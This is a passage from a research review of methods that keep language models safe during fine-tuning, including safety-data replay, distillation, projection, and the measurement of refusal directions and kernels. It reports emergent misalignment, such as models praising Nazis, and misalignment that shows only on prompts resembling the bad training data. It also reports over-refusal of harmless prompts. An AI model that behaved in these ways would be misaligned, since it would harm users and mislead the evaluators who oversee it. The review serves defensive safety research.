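1. Prompt the model to write requests on chosen safety topics, then have it answer them.
2. Remove requests that are unusually predictable or unpredictable, near-duplicates, and requests that have drifted off topic.
3. Use a separate safety classifier to find unsafe answers, and rewrite them as safe ones.
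4. Take half of the replay set from the rewritten cases, if there are enough, and half from requests that the model answered safely.

The table gives the average ASR over five tasks with 10% safety data in the mixture. Original data were available only for OLMo2.

| Model | No replay | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original data | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
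| Llama-3-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | – | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | – | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | – | 13.7% |

GR-SAP lowered the ASR in all four models, and a public dataset did better only for Mistral. BeaverTails again badly damaged Llama and Qwen. The comparison with original data is limited because OLMo2 complied with only 1% of harmful prompts even without replay, so two replay sets of quite different quality could give nearly the same result.

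Fang and colleagues argue that self-generated data work because they resemble the original data. They cite a bound on the loss of safety. One part of the bound is inversely proportional to the weight of the safety term, and the other parts grow with the mismatch between the self-generated and original prompts and answers. They measured this mismatch for OLMo2 with MAUVE, a similarity score between 0 and 1. GR-SAP scored 0.46 for prompts and 0.65 for answers, compared with 0.32 and 0.22 for Aegis.

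These scores show that GR-SAP is closer to the original data than the public sets are, but 0.46 is hardly the minimal mismatch that Fang and colleagues describe. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in their argument is infinite if the original data contain any kind of prompt that the generator never produces. The bound also does not predict the sharp rise in Llama's ASR at larger safety shares.

Their own test of the processing steps suggests another explanation for the results. For Llama, the average ASR was 6.3% without replay, 5.9% with the unprocessed self-generated data and 6.0% after filtering the requests. Removing the unsafe answers reduced it to 5.0%, while rewriting them reduced it to 0.6%. Replaying the model's own behaviour unchanged did very little, and nearly all the benefit came from correcting its failures. In OLMo2, which had few failures to correct, the processing made hardly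 any difference.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested self-generated replay on general abilities, where the model's own output needs less correction. A model with two million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Ordinary training destroyed each earlier skill. To prevent this, the researchers sampled examples of the old tasks from a frozen copy of the model before each new task and added them to the training data, which eliminated the forgetting.

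In a larger test, the researchers pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on web text and then trained it on mathematics. Replaying text the model had generated itself prevented forgetting as well as replaying real pretraining text did. The most effective method penalised changes in the model's next-token probabilities on the replayed text. Ordinary training on the same text was only slightly worse.

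That difference mattered when the replay text did not come from the model's original training data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data were unavailable, so they replayed either OLMo 3's public pretraining data or text that Llama wrote when prompted with only the start-of-text marker. Both sources prevented almost all the forgetting when used with the penalty on changed probabilities. With ordinary training, the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model was learning a new distribution. BeaverTails may do harm in a similar way, by teaching new answers instead of preserving old ones.

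Given only an opening marker, Llama wrote text such as the start of a medical paper, a passage about Cinderella and Python code. Such text seems unlikely to contain many harmful requests followed by refusals, so preserving refusal probably requires prompts on the right subjects, as in GR-SAP.

Even perfect replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no room for the new material. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with six million weights holds at most about three megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models of that size, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish while replaying self-generated text. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. In the theory's terms, the two tasks were no longer jointly realisable for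 the second model. Refusal probably takes up far less room than a language, so this limit may matter less for safety.

In these experiments, lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but they needed proportionally more steps, and below a certain point they brought no further benefit. Replay allowed Marek and colleagues to train quickly at a high rate with little forgetting. Users have a reason to want a high rate, because Zhang and colleagues found that raising it tenfold generally improved task accuracy, although it also substantially increased the loss of safety. They used the higher rate in their DataRx comparisons, so the low ASRs with Aegis are evidence that suitable safety examples can protect refusal at that rate.

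### Misbehaviour that general safety data miss

The experiments so far measured compliance with openly harmful requests or jailbreaks, which resemble the prompts in safety datasets. Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's judgement in situations that those datasets don't cover.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which every answer is acceptable but would be wrong in a related situation. One set includes advice that a wildlife survey should keep its raw sound recordings, and the matching test asks about recordings made in people's homes. A second set, about selecting farm animals by sex, is paired with test questions about gender equality. A third, made up of factual accounts of dangerous acts, is paired with test questions about people's physical safety.

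They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with three to eight billion weights each, on 1,000 examples from each set. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that a judge model rates as clearly contrary to human values. The ranges in the table cover the four models. The last column gives the number of good examples from the tested subject that brought the rate back to about its starting level.

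| Subject of the test | Rate before training | Rate after training | Targeted examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% | 25 |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% | 50 |
| Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% | 10–50 |

General safety data were far less effective. Bakman and colleagues added between 500 and 4,000 safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that spans 19 categories of harm, and separately tried the 2,483 examples from Bianchi and colleagues. The privacy rate remained high in all four models, even with four times as much safety data as task data, and it didn't fall steadily as the amount grew. Fifty relevant examples did more for privacy than 4,000 general ones. A few other results improved modestly, such as those of the Qwen models on gender equality.

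The researchers traced the problem to how the models represented the questions internally. Before training, the models represented the test questions much like the training questions, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. Adding the average shift of the training questions to the original model's representations of the test questions was enough to cause bad answers. When the researchers reduced the similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. This explanation is close to the linear account of forgetting.

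Ordinary safety tests wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the same models gave misaligned answers to at most 2% of standard questions about broad misbehaviour. The effect may be less common in practice, because Bakman and colleagues designed the pairs to produce it, but they also found a milder version in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. Training on 391 harmless examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one fears a flat tyre, increased unfair choices between groups of people more than training on 391 random examples did.

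In emergent misalignment, the training data themselves are bad, and the damage spreads much further. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether interleaving helpful answers to harmless requests could prevent this. They used bad examples about code, law, medicine and security, and added 1% to 50% ordinary data.

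Randomly chosen ordinary data reduced the misalignment only moderately and made the model's answers less coherent, especially in large amounts. Kaczér and colleagues then looked for examples that a misaligned model finds much less likely than an aligned one does. For a request-answer pair d, their score is

s(d) = (L_mis(d) − L_aligned(d)) / (L_aligned(d) + ε).

L is the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens, and the small constant ε stops very low values of L_aligned from dominating the ranking. L_mis is an average over several deliberately misaligned models, none of them trained on the dataset under test. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and training on these made answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed them. The remaining examples prevented emergent misalignment, kept answers fairly coherent and didn't stop the model from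 learning harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues judged this the best overall of the methods they compared. A penalty for drifting from the original model also prevented the misalignment, but interfered with learning a task very different from the model's usual behaviour.

A later study, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to doubt such results unless the tests include prompts that resemble the bad data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% for models trained with only 20% insecure code.

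The same thing happened when the good and bad data were very similar. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Training on ordinary conversations after the insecure code instead of mixing them in had the same weakness, even with 10,000 examples.

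Kaczér and colleagues selected which examples to use, but Dubiński and colleagues used ordinary data without selection. Selected examples might also suppress the hidden misalignment, but finding out would require tests with prompts that resemble the bad data.

### What the failures share, and where the studies disagree

In all these failures, the prompts the model failed on were more like the task data than like the replayed data. Lyu and colleagues had found the same pattern with harmful requests disguised as school mathematics. In a kernel model, the residual k(x, x|R) stays large at such prompts, and replaying more examples that are far from them barely reduces it.

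A developer can make the replay set more like the task, since the task data are available before training. Zhang and colleagues compared DataRx with a method that rewrites safety examples in the format and style of the task. For Llama, this rewriting lowered the average ASR from 59.2% to 20.5% with BeaverTails and from 7.5% to 6.1% with Aegis. They tested it on ordinary harmful prompts, so the results don't show how well it works on prompts that resemble the task. It is harder to work out which neighbouring situations are at risk, and Bakman and colleagues have no general method for doing so.

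The studies disagree most clearly about refusals. Pham and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues select only refusals, while Kaczér and colleagues remove them, probably because they were trying to prevent different kinds of damage. Refusals directly train a model to handle harmful requests, but they teach it little about giving sound advice on ordinary questions. A developer who wants to prevent both kinds of damage probably needs both refusals and helpful answers, and the helpful answers may also limit over-refusal.

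Evidence also conflicts on whether the model should write the answers. Fang and colleagues found GR-SAP much better than Aegis for Llama at a 10% share. Zhang and colleagues tested random GR-SAP examples at one per 100 task examples, and Llama's ASR was 12.0%, higher than with random Aegis examples. Rewriting the Aegis answers in Llama's own words also made them less effective, raising the ASR from 7.5% to 12.2%. The two GR-SAP results may be compatible, because corrected failures make up less than a tenth of the generated data. A random sample would contain few of them, whereas Fang and colleagues filled up to half of their replay set with them. Choosing GR-SAP examples with DataRx lowered Llama's ASR from 12.0% to 3.4%, which fits this explanation. These figures are less certain than the others because some entries in the same table conflict with the paper's main results.

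If that explanation is right, whether an answer corrects a mistake matters more than who wrote it. Replaying only the model's failures has a risk, though, because in linear models, correcting the error on one example can shift it to another that the learner doesn't replay. GR-SAP's even split between corrected failures and requests that the model already answered safely is a sensible precaution.

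## Experiments on the training signal and on several tasks in sequence

Replaying a prompt can preserve a model's old behaviour or teach it new behaviour, depending on the training target. If the target is a written safe answer, training pushes the model towards that answer, whatever the model did before. With logit distillation, the target is the earlier model's output scores, so training mainly preserves that model's behaviour.

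Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the two signals by using the same replayed prompts for both. Their loss is

L = L_task + β · L_written + α · L_logits,

where L_written is the ordinary loss on written safe answers, and L_logits is the mean squared difference between the current model's scores and the original model's scores on those same answers. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training: neither signal, written answers only, distillation only, or both.

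The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models with LoRA on three tasks in turn: generating code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. During every task, they also trained on the same 500 safety examples, which paired 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. They took these prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset and kept only those that the original model handled correctly. With three passes per task, the model went through the replay set nine times.

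The replayed examples made up 9% of each mixture, but the written answers had a larger share of the loss. The software averaged the task loss and the replay loss separately within each small batch, so one replayed example could count as much as all the task examples in the batch. The researchers used batches of four for a third model, Gemma-2-9B, and at that size the written answers would receive about a quarter of the total weight.

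### Safety loss over several tasks

Without replay, both models became less safe in every order of the three tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) on 240 direct requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama, averaged over the six orders. The final ASR depended strongly on which task came last. For each task, the table shows the average of the two orders that end with it.

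| Last task | Mistral, final ASR | Llama, final ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| German summaries | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Code | 62.5% | 22.1% |

The three tasks kept this ranking when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the Mistral runs with a different random seed. But the harm from the science questions depended on their position in the sequence. When they came first, they raised Llama's ASR only from 5.8% to 10.4%, so they did most of their damage after the model had already been trained on the other two tasks. A later task can also reverse some of the loss. In one order, training on code lowered Mistral's ASR from 72.9% to 57.9%.

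The damage builds up even when every round uses the same task. Three rounds of fine-tuning on code, with a third as much data in total, raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

Bach and colleagues also found that task order strongly affected the ASR. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on random samples from four tasks in sequence, the ASR averaged over the stages of training was 31.9% in one order and 7.8% in another, although the two orders differed only in that the middle two tasks were swapped. Order mattered much less in *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. That score averages refusal with truthfulness and freedom from social bias, which may hide differences in refusal alone. The three tasks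 may also have been about equally damaging to safety.

Testing a task on a fresh model is therefore a poor guide to what the same task will do later in a sequence.

### Written answers and distillation compared

The next table gives the results after three tasks, averaged over three of the six task orders. OR-Bench-hard and XSTest are sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and their columns show how many of these prompts the models refused.

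| Training | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, OR-Bench-hard | Mistral, XSTest | Llama, ASR | Llama, OR-Bench-hard | Llama, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
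| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Before fine-tuning, Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests. Written answers nearly eliminated this compliance but caused a fivefold rise in refusals on OR-Bench-hard. Distillation prevented fine-tuning from increasing ASR, but left Mistral close to its starting values on all three measures. The same contrast appeared on three other sets of harmful prompts. On AdvBench, for example, Mistral's ASR was 0% with written answers and 30.3% with distillation.

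Combining the signals gave Mistral a somewhat higher ASR than written answers alone, but somewhat less over-refusal. Llama did better with the combination, which kept the ASR near 1% and cut refusals on XSTest from 24.9% to 10.5%.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that the effects of written answers and distillation aren't additive. Adding written answers lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points without distillation and by 39.6 with it. Part of that difference comes from the lower starting point with distillation, since an ASR of 46.7% can't fall by 68.6 points. The interaction in over-refusal is more informative. Distillation alone raised Mistral's refusals on XSTest by about 5 points, but lowered them by nearly 11 when added to written answers.

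They also tried a replay set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, using both signals on Mistral in two task orders. Refusals on OR-Bench-hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in the first order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the second. The ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second. Even with more harmless examples, the model refused about half of the OR-Bench-hard prompts, compared with 13% before fine-tuning.

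None of this appears in the downstream task scores. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was at most 1.2 points with replay and up to 2.3 without it. A developer who checked only task scores and ASR would choose written answers and miss the over-refusal.

Several checks support the main contrast. Replay runs took about 10% more training steps than ordinary fine-tuning, but a control run with the same number of steps and no replay signal changed the average rates by at most 3.3 points. Three random seeds in one task order gave similar results. Gemma-2-9B, also tested in one task order, had an attack success rate of 2.1% before fine-tuning, 15.4% after fine-tuning without replay, 1.2% with written answers and 2.1% with distillation. Its refusals on OR-Bench-hard rose from 79.0% to 91.6% with written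 answers and to 82.4% with distillation.

The experiments covered only LoRA training on models with seven to nine billion weights, and automatic judges scored every answer without a human check. The researchers did not vary the size of the replay set. That matters for the over-refusal result because a few dozen to a few hundred safety examples were often enough in earlier experiments, so nine passes over 500 examples may have been far more than these models needed. Less training on written answers might have kept most of the safety gain with fewer needless refusals.

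### Retention and new safety training

In the theory, successful replay preserves the model's behaviour on the old task, and distillation does this directly. On Llama, distillation kept the ASR at 4.9%, close to the original 5.8%. It also preserved Llama's tendency to over-refuse. The original model refused 72.4% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts, and the model fine-tuned with distillation refused 74.9%, while fine-tuning without replay happened to cut the rate to 11.1%.

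Written answers taught Mistral new safety behaviour during fine-tuning. Its ASR ended 51 points below the starting value, which retention can't explain because the original model never had that behaviour. With Llama, retention and new learning are harder to tell apart, because preserving the original behaviour would account for most of the fall from 38.3% to 1.2%. But refusals on XSTest were five times as common as in the original model, so Llama also learned something new.

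The size of the change is surprising, since the original models already refused every harmful prompt in the replay set. The kernel account suggests a possible reason: any change δ in the outputs on the replayed prompts spreads to similar prompts. The WildJailbreak refusals were worded differently from the models' own, and the ordinary training loss keeps falling as a model grows more confident, even after it gives the right answer. Both make δ non-zero, whereas distillation is meant to keep it at zero.

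The same distinction may explain the over-refusal that Alssum and colleagues found, because their main replay method used only logit distillation. If distillation mostly copies old behaviour, much of that over-refusal probably came from the original safety training.

A developer should therefore first measure how reliably the original model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, because distillation preserves this behaviour, whether good or bad. If the model often complies with harmful requests, as Mistral did, the developer needs written answers or a separate round of safety training.

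### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, investigated whether similarity between prompts causes over-refusal. They fine-tuned three models that had no earlier safety training on a mix of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused over 90% of harmful prompts, but also more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

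During training, the researchers estimated the neural tangent kernel for the first token of the answer, where a refusal usually begins. They compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful, and 25 ordinary prompts. The kernel similarity between the harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was high from the start and changed little, so training the model to refuse one group made it more likely to refuse the other. The probability of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

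Lu and colleagues propose a stage before safety training that pushes the model's internal representations of the two groups apart. They report that this reduced over-refusal while keeping the safety gain. One of their five over-refusal tests consists of the same 250 XSTest prompts used in the new stage, so the other four are better evidence.

Helpful answers in the replay set should limit the spread, but only for harmless prompts similar to the ones replayed. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, the harmful prompts were plain requests, while the harmless ones imitated the elaborate style of a jailbreak. A model could therefore fit much of the replay set by refusing plain requests on sensitive subjects and answering elaborate ones. This shortcut would cause over-refusal on XSTest, whose prompts are plain. It might also make the model comply with harmful requests in jailbreak style,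 which HarmBench's direct requests wouldn't reveal. A simple way to test this explanation would be to add plain harmless prompts to the replay set.

### Whether protection lasts

With both signals, the protection lasted through all three tasks in every order that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried. The final ASR was 6.2% to 8.8% for Mistral and 0.8% to 2.1% for Llama, always below the original model's.

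The protection from simple mixing was less lasting in the longer task sequence tested by Guo, Wu and Yiu, who added 10% safety data from BeaverTails to each task. The table shows their combined safety score for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where higher is safer.

| After training on | No safety data | 10% safety data | *SafeAnchor* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
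| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Mixing roughly halved the loss over the first three tasks, but the score kept falling by six to nine points with each new task. The choice of dataset may explain much of this, since random BeaverTails examples also did harm in the DataRx experiments. By contrast, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used prompts that the original model had handled correctly and gave extra weight to the written answers. The two results therefore don't conflict, but they show that a fixed 10% doesn't guarantee protection over a long sequence of tasks.

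The *SafeAnchor* method uses projection to remove the part of each task update along directions important for a set of 500 safety examples. It also penalizes changes to the model's output on those examples and runs a short round of replay if a safety check fails after a task. Projection alone raised the score after three tasks from about 44 to about 80, and a less strict version reached 82.4. The penalty added 1.3 points and the occasional replay added 1.5. In a kernel model trained to convergence, projection and replay through data mixing would end at the same weights, so the large gap between them here suggests that mixing had not converged or that its safety data were poor.

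These figures should be treated with some caution, because the paper also gives 91.4 as the original refusal rate on a separate set of check prompts. A refusal rate and an average of three different measures are unlikely to match exactly.

*SafeAnchor* still lost about two points per task, possibly because its penalty compares each model with the one from the previous task, so small losses can accumulate. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always used the original model's scores, so their target stayed fixed. Neither study went beyond five tasks, so it is unknown how long either kind of protection would last.

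### The refusal direction as a measure of safety

Researchers can also look inside the model for retained safety behaviour. They compute a refusal direction by averaging the model's internal activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. In many models, removing this direction from the activations stops most refusals, and adding it causes refusals.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning three chat models and found that it drifted in all of them, most sharply at the start of training. They then penalised changes in how far the activations on the training data extended along the original direction. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety, while a strong one also reduced task performance. *RefusalGuard* similarly reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on ten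 harmful examples, its refusal directions moved away from the original ones as its ASR rose.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the safest model was not the one whose refusal direction moved least, which suggests that drift did not cause the loss of safety. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the direction is unchanged. The last column gives the share of Llama's refusals that disappeared when they removed the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction.

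| Training | Mistral, similarity | Mistral, ASR | Llama, similarity | Llama, ASR | Llama, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.74 | 69.6% | 0.89 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Written answers | 0.72 | 1.0% | 0.83 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Distillation | 0.98 | 46.7% | 1.00 | 4.9% | 71% |
| Both | 0.96 | 7.1% | 0.99 | 1.4% | 54% |

For Mistral, training without replay and training on written answers moved the direction by about the same amount, but the model complied with most harmful requests after the first and almost none after the second. Similarity to the original direction therefore indicates how much of the old mechanism survives, but safety can also come from a new mechanism.

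After training on written answers, Llama's refusals hardly depended on the direction the researchers extracted. They tested only one layer and 60 prompts, so this doesn't prove that refusal had spread over many directions. Another direction or layer might account for the refusals.

Du and colleagues and *RefusalGuard* report findings compatible with this. Their main comparisons concern training that weakens an existing refusal mechanism, where drift is a plausible warning sign. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found that, among the runs without written answers, ASR was lower where the direction had moved less. Drift stops working as a warning sign once the training data include written refusals, because these can change the mechanism while strengthening refusal.

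### Alternating safety and task training

An older method, Lisa, combines replay with a limit on how far the weights can move. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) first alternated between training on safety data and training on the user's data. This worked less well when they shortened the safety phase to save computing time. With 500 steps in each phase, 46.0% of answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. With 100 safety steps and 900 task steps, 48.4% were unsafe, not far below the 51.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

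They attributed the problem to drift, meaning that each phase carried the weights too far from the solution of the other. Lisa therefore adds a penalty to both phases,

(ρ/2) · ‖w − w_last‖²,

where w_last is the weights at the end of the previous phase. A larger ρ keeps each phase closer to its starting point.

The next table gives the results for Llama-2-7B after training on film reviews, either clean or with 10% harmful examples mixed in.

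| Method | Unsafe answers, clean data | Unsafe answers, 10% harmful data | Task accuracy, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| Simple mixing | 33.8% | 43.9% | 95.2% |
| Alternation only | 34.3% | 49.0% | 95.2% |
| Lisa (alternation and penalty) | 34.9% | 40.2% | 94.8% |
| Penalty only | 31.4% | 32.3% | 87.3% |

Simple mixing did better than alternation, as in the linear model, but the amount of safety data may have differed between the two. Each of Lisa's cycles also ends with task steps, whereas Deng and colleagues' sequential replay ends with the old examples.

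The penalty accounts for most of Lisa's safety gain. Used alone, it gave the fewest unsafe answers, but the model learned the task less well because the penalty kept its weights near their starting values. Adding safety phases let the weights move further and restored the accuracy. On mathematics, however, Llama-2 was still less accurate with Lisa (17.9%) than after ordinary fine-tuning (22.1%).

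Lisa did not help with clean film reviews, probably because these did almost no damage. Alssum and colleagues later obtained much lower ASRs with Lisa, including on clean mathematics data, but Du and colleagues say it performs poorly on conversations involving complex reasoning.

### Leaving out the most disruptive task examples

Bach and colleagues try to reduce the damage through the choice of task data, without using any safety examples.

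Their method scores each task example by the length of its gradient, which measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights. For every batch, it takes three steps:

1. Discard examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average, which leaves about 68%.
2. Compute the gradient of each remaining example separately.
3. Train on the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, keeping 20% of the original batch.

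In a first test, fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on random Dolly examples, the baseline, raised its attack success rate to 12.7%. The same number of examples raised it to 18.4% when they had the largest gradients, but to only 5.8% when their gradients were near the median. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

They then trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives the ASR averaged over the four stages.

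| Task data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Random selection helped a little, so training on less data can't explain most of the gain. Average task performance with the median rule was about the same as with all the data for Llama and higher for the two Qwen models. Choosing the smallest gradients was safer than the median rule but scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the tasks. Computing the extra gradients made training take about 1.5 times as long.

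Gradient clipping, which limits the length of every gradient, was much less effective, lowering Qwen2.5's ASR only to 31.2% at its best setting. Clipping shortens the steps but still trains on the same examples, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than step size.

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly classification and short factual questions. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median. Chat models usually answer at length, so a one-word target is very unlikely under the original model and produces a large gradient. This might help explain why science questions did so much damage when they were the last task in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments. But short answers can't be the whole explanation, because the same questions did little damage to Llama when they were the first task, and training on one-word labels for film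 reviews hardly weakened refusal in Alssum and colleagues' experiments.

Filtering can't repair a model that is already unsafe, and it doesn't train the model on any harmful prompts. It may still combine well with replay, since filtering changes the task data while replay protects chosen outputs. If filtering leaves fewer disruptive task examples, a small replay set that uses distillation might be enough, which would avoid much of the over-refusal that comes with written answers.

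## Measurements of what the theory assumes

Many of the explanations so far draw on linear and kernel models. For example, kernel theory explains why replayed refusals protect a model better against direct harmful requests than against those disguised as mathematics. Such explanations hold only if language models roughly meet the theory's assumptions. Researchers have measured several of these assumptions in real models, though rarely on safety data.

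### Does fine-tuning stay close to a kernel model?

A fixed kernel describes fine-tuning well if the outputs change almost linearly with the weights and the gradients hardly change. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested both conditions on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per label and five random draws of the examples. Each task had to pass three checks:

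- Kernel regression with the gradients from before fine-tuning reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- A linear approximation of the model recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel's entries change, on average, by less than twice their original size.

Kernel regression consistently passed its check on 12 tasks, and eight of these tasks consistently passed all three checks. On film reviews with 16 examples per label, kernel regression scored 88.3% and fine-tuning 89.0%. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, kernel regression scored 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%. The approximation also failed on the polarity of very short phrases and on three tasks about how two sentences relate. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and they are loose enough that a linear approximation that misses nearly half of the improvement still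 passes.

The failures fit a theorem in the same paper, under which a very wide model behaves like a kernel if pretraining has already taught it nearly everything the task requires and the prompt puts the task in a familiar form. The prompt for TREC was only a colon. When Malladi and colleagues used no prompt and added a new output layer instead, kernel regression fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt had been 3 points. School mathematics in an ordinary chat format probably comes close to meeting both conditions. Fine-tuning also departed from kernel behaviour on a news task that kernel regression could solve, which Malladi and colleagues attribute to the large learning rate that gave the best accuracy.

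Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured kernels in much larger chat models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on financial, medical, legal and psychological data and compared the kernel after each pass with the original. The cosine between the two was mostly above 0.99, and it stayed above 0.985 even when they trained all the weights on the financial data. Kernel regression came close to fine-tuning: 71.6% against 77.3% in finance, 54.5% against 52.4% in law and 88.4% against 85.1% in psychology.

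By Wang and colleagues' theorem, using the original kernel when the cosine is 0.99 can cause an error of up to about 14% of the kernel's size. That error could be much larger than the part of a prompt that replay leaves unprotected, which is only 2% of the prompt's squared length when the replayed prompt has similarity 0.99 to it. The measurements are therefore better support for broad statements about which prompts resemble each other than for precise bounds.

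A developer can push fine-tuning towards the linear case by penalising distance from the starting weights, but the gain is modest. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa with LoRA in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026). On a grammar task, a moderate penalty reduced the distance between the model's outputs and those of its linear version from 1.47 to 1.12, with almost no loss of accuracy. On film reviews, the same penalty reduced the distance from 2.79 to 2.30, but weaker penalties increased it.

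Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that a fixed picture is misleading for safety in particular. Suppose the task gradient g starts out perpendicular to the few directions in the weights on which refusal depends. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by about

−t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g,

where (∇g)g describes how the gradient turns as the weights move. If it turns towards the sensitive directions, movement along them grows as t². The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, and so as t⁴. A developer who looked only at the first gradient would expect no damage.

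This is a good argument against defences that rely on the first gradient, but it doesn't rule out a kernel model. The gradient also changes direction during training in ordinary linear regression. It is a sum over the task examples, and two examples' contributions along a sensitive direction can cancel at first, then stop cancelling once the model has fitted one of them. Replaying the right safety examples would still work in that case.

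Springer and colleagues couldn't measure how the sensitive directions turn during fine-tuning in large models because the computation takes too much compute, so they measured how far each finished update overlapped with the directions that were sensitive before fine-tuning. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was mostly larger for the datasets that did more harm, as expected if the sensitive directions stay fixed. With LoRA, they found no clear relationship. This is a difficulty for the theory because most of the safety experiments use LoRA, and Malladi and colleagues had proved that LoRA with enough added weights barely changes the kernel.

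The evidence supports using a kernel as a rough guide to short fine-tuning on tasks the model can already nearly solve. There is no such evidence for refusal. Lu and colleagues estimated a kernel for harmful and harmless prompts, but in models that were learning to refuse. None of these studies tracked the kernel between harmful prompts and task prompts while a safety-trained model was losing its refusals.

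### How many directions does refusal use?

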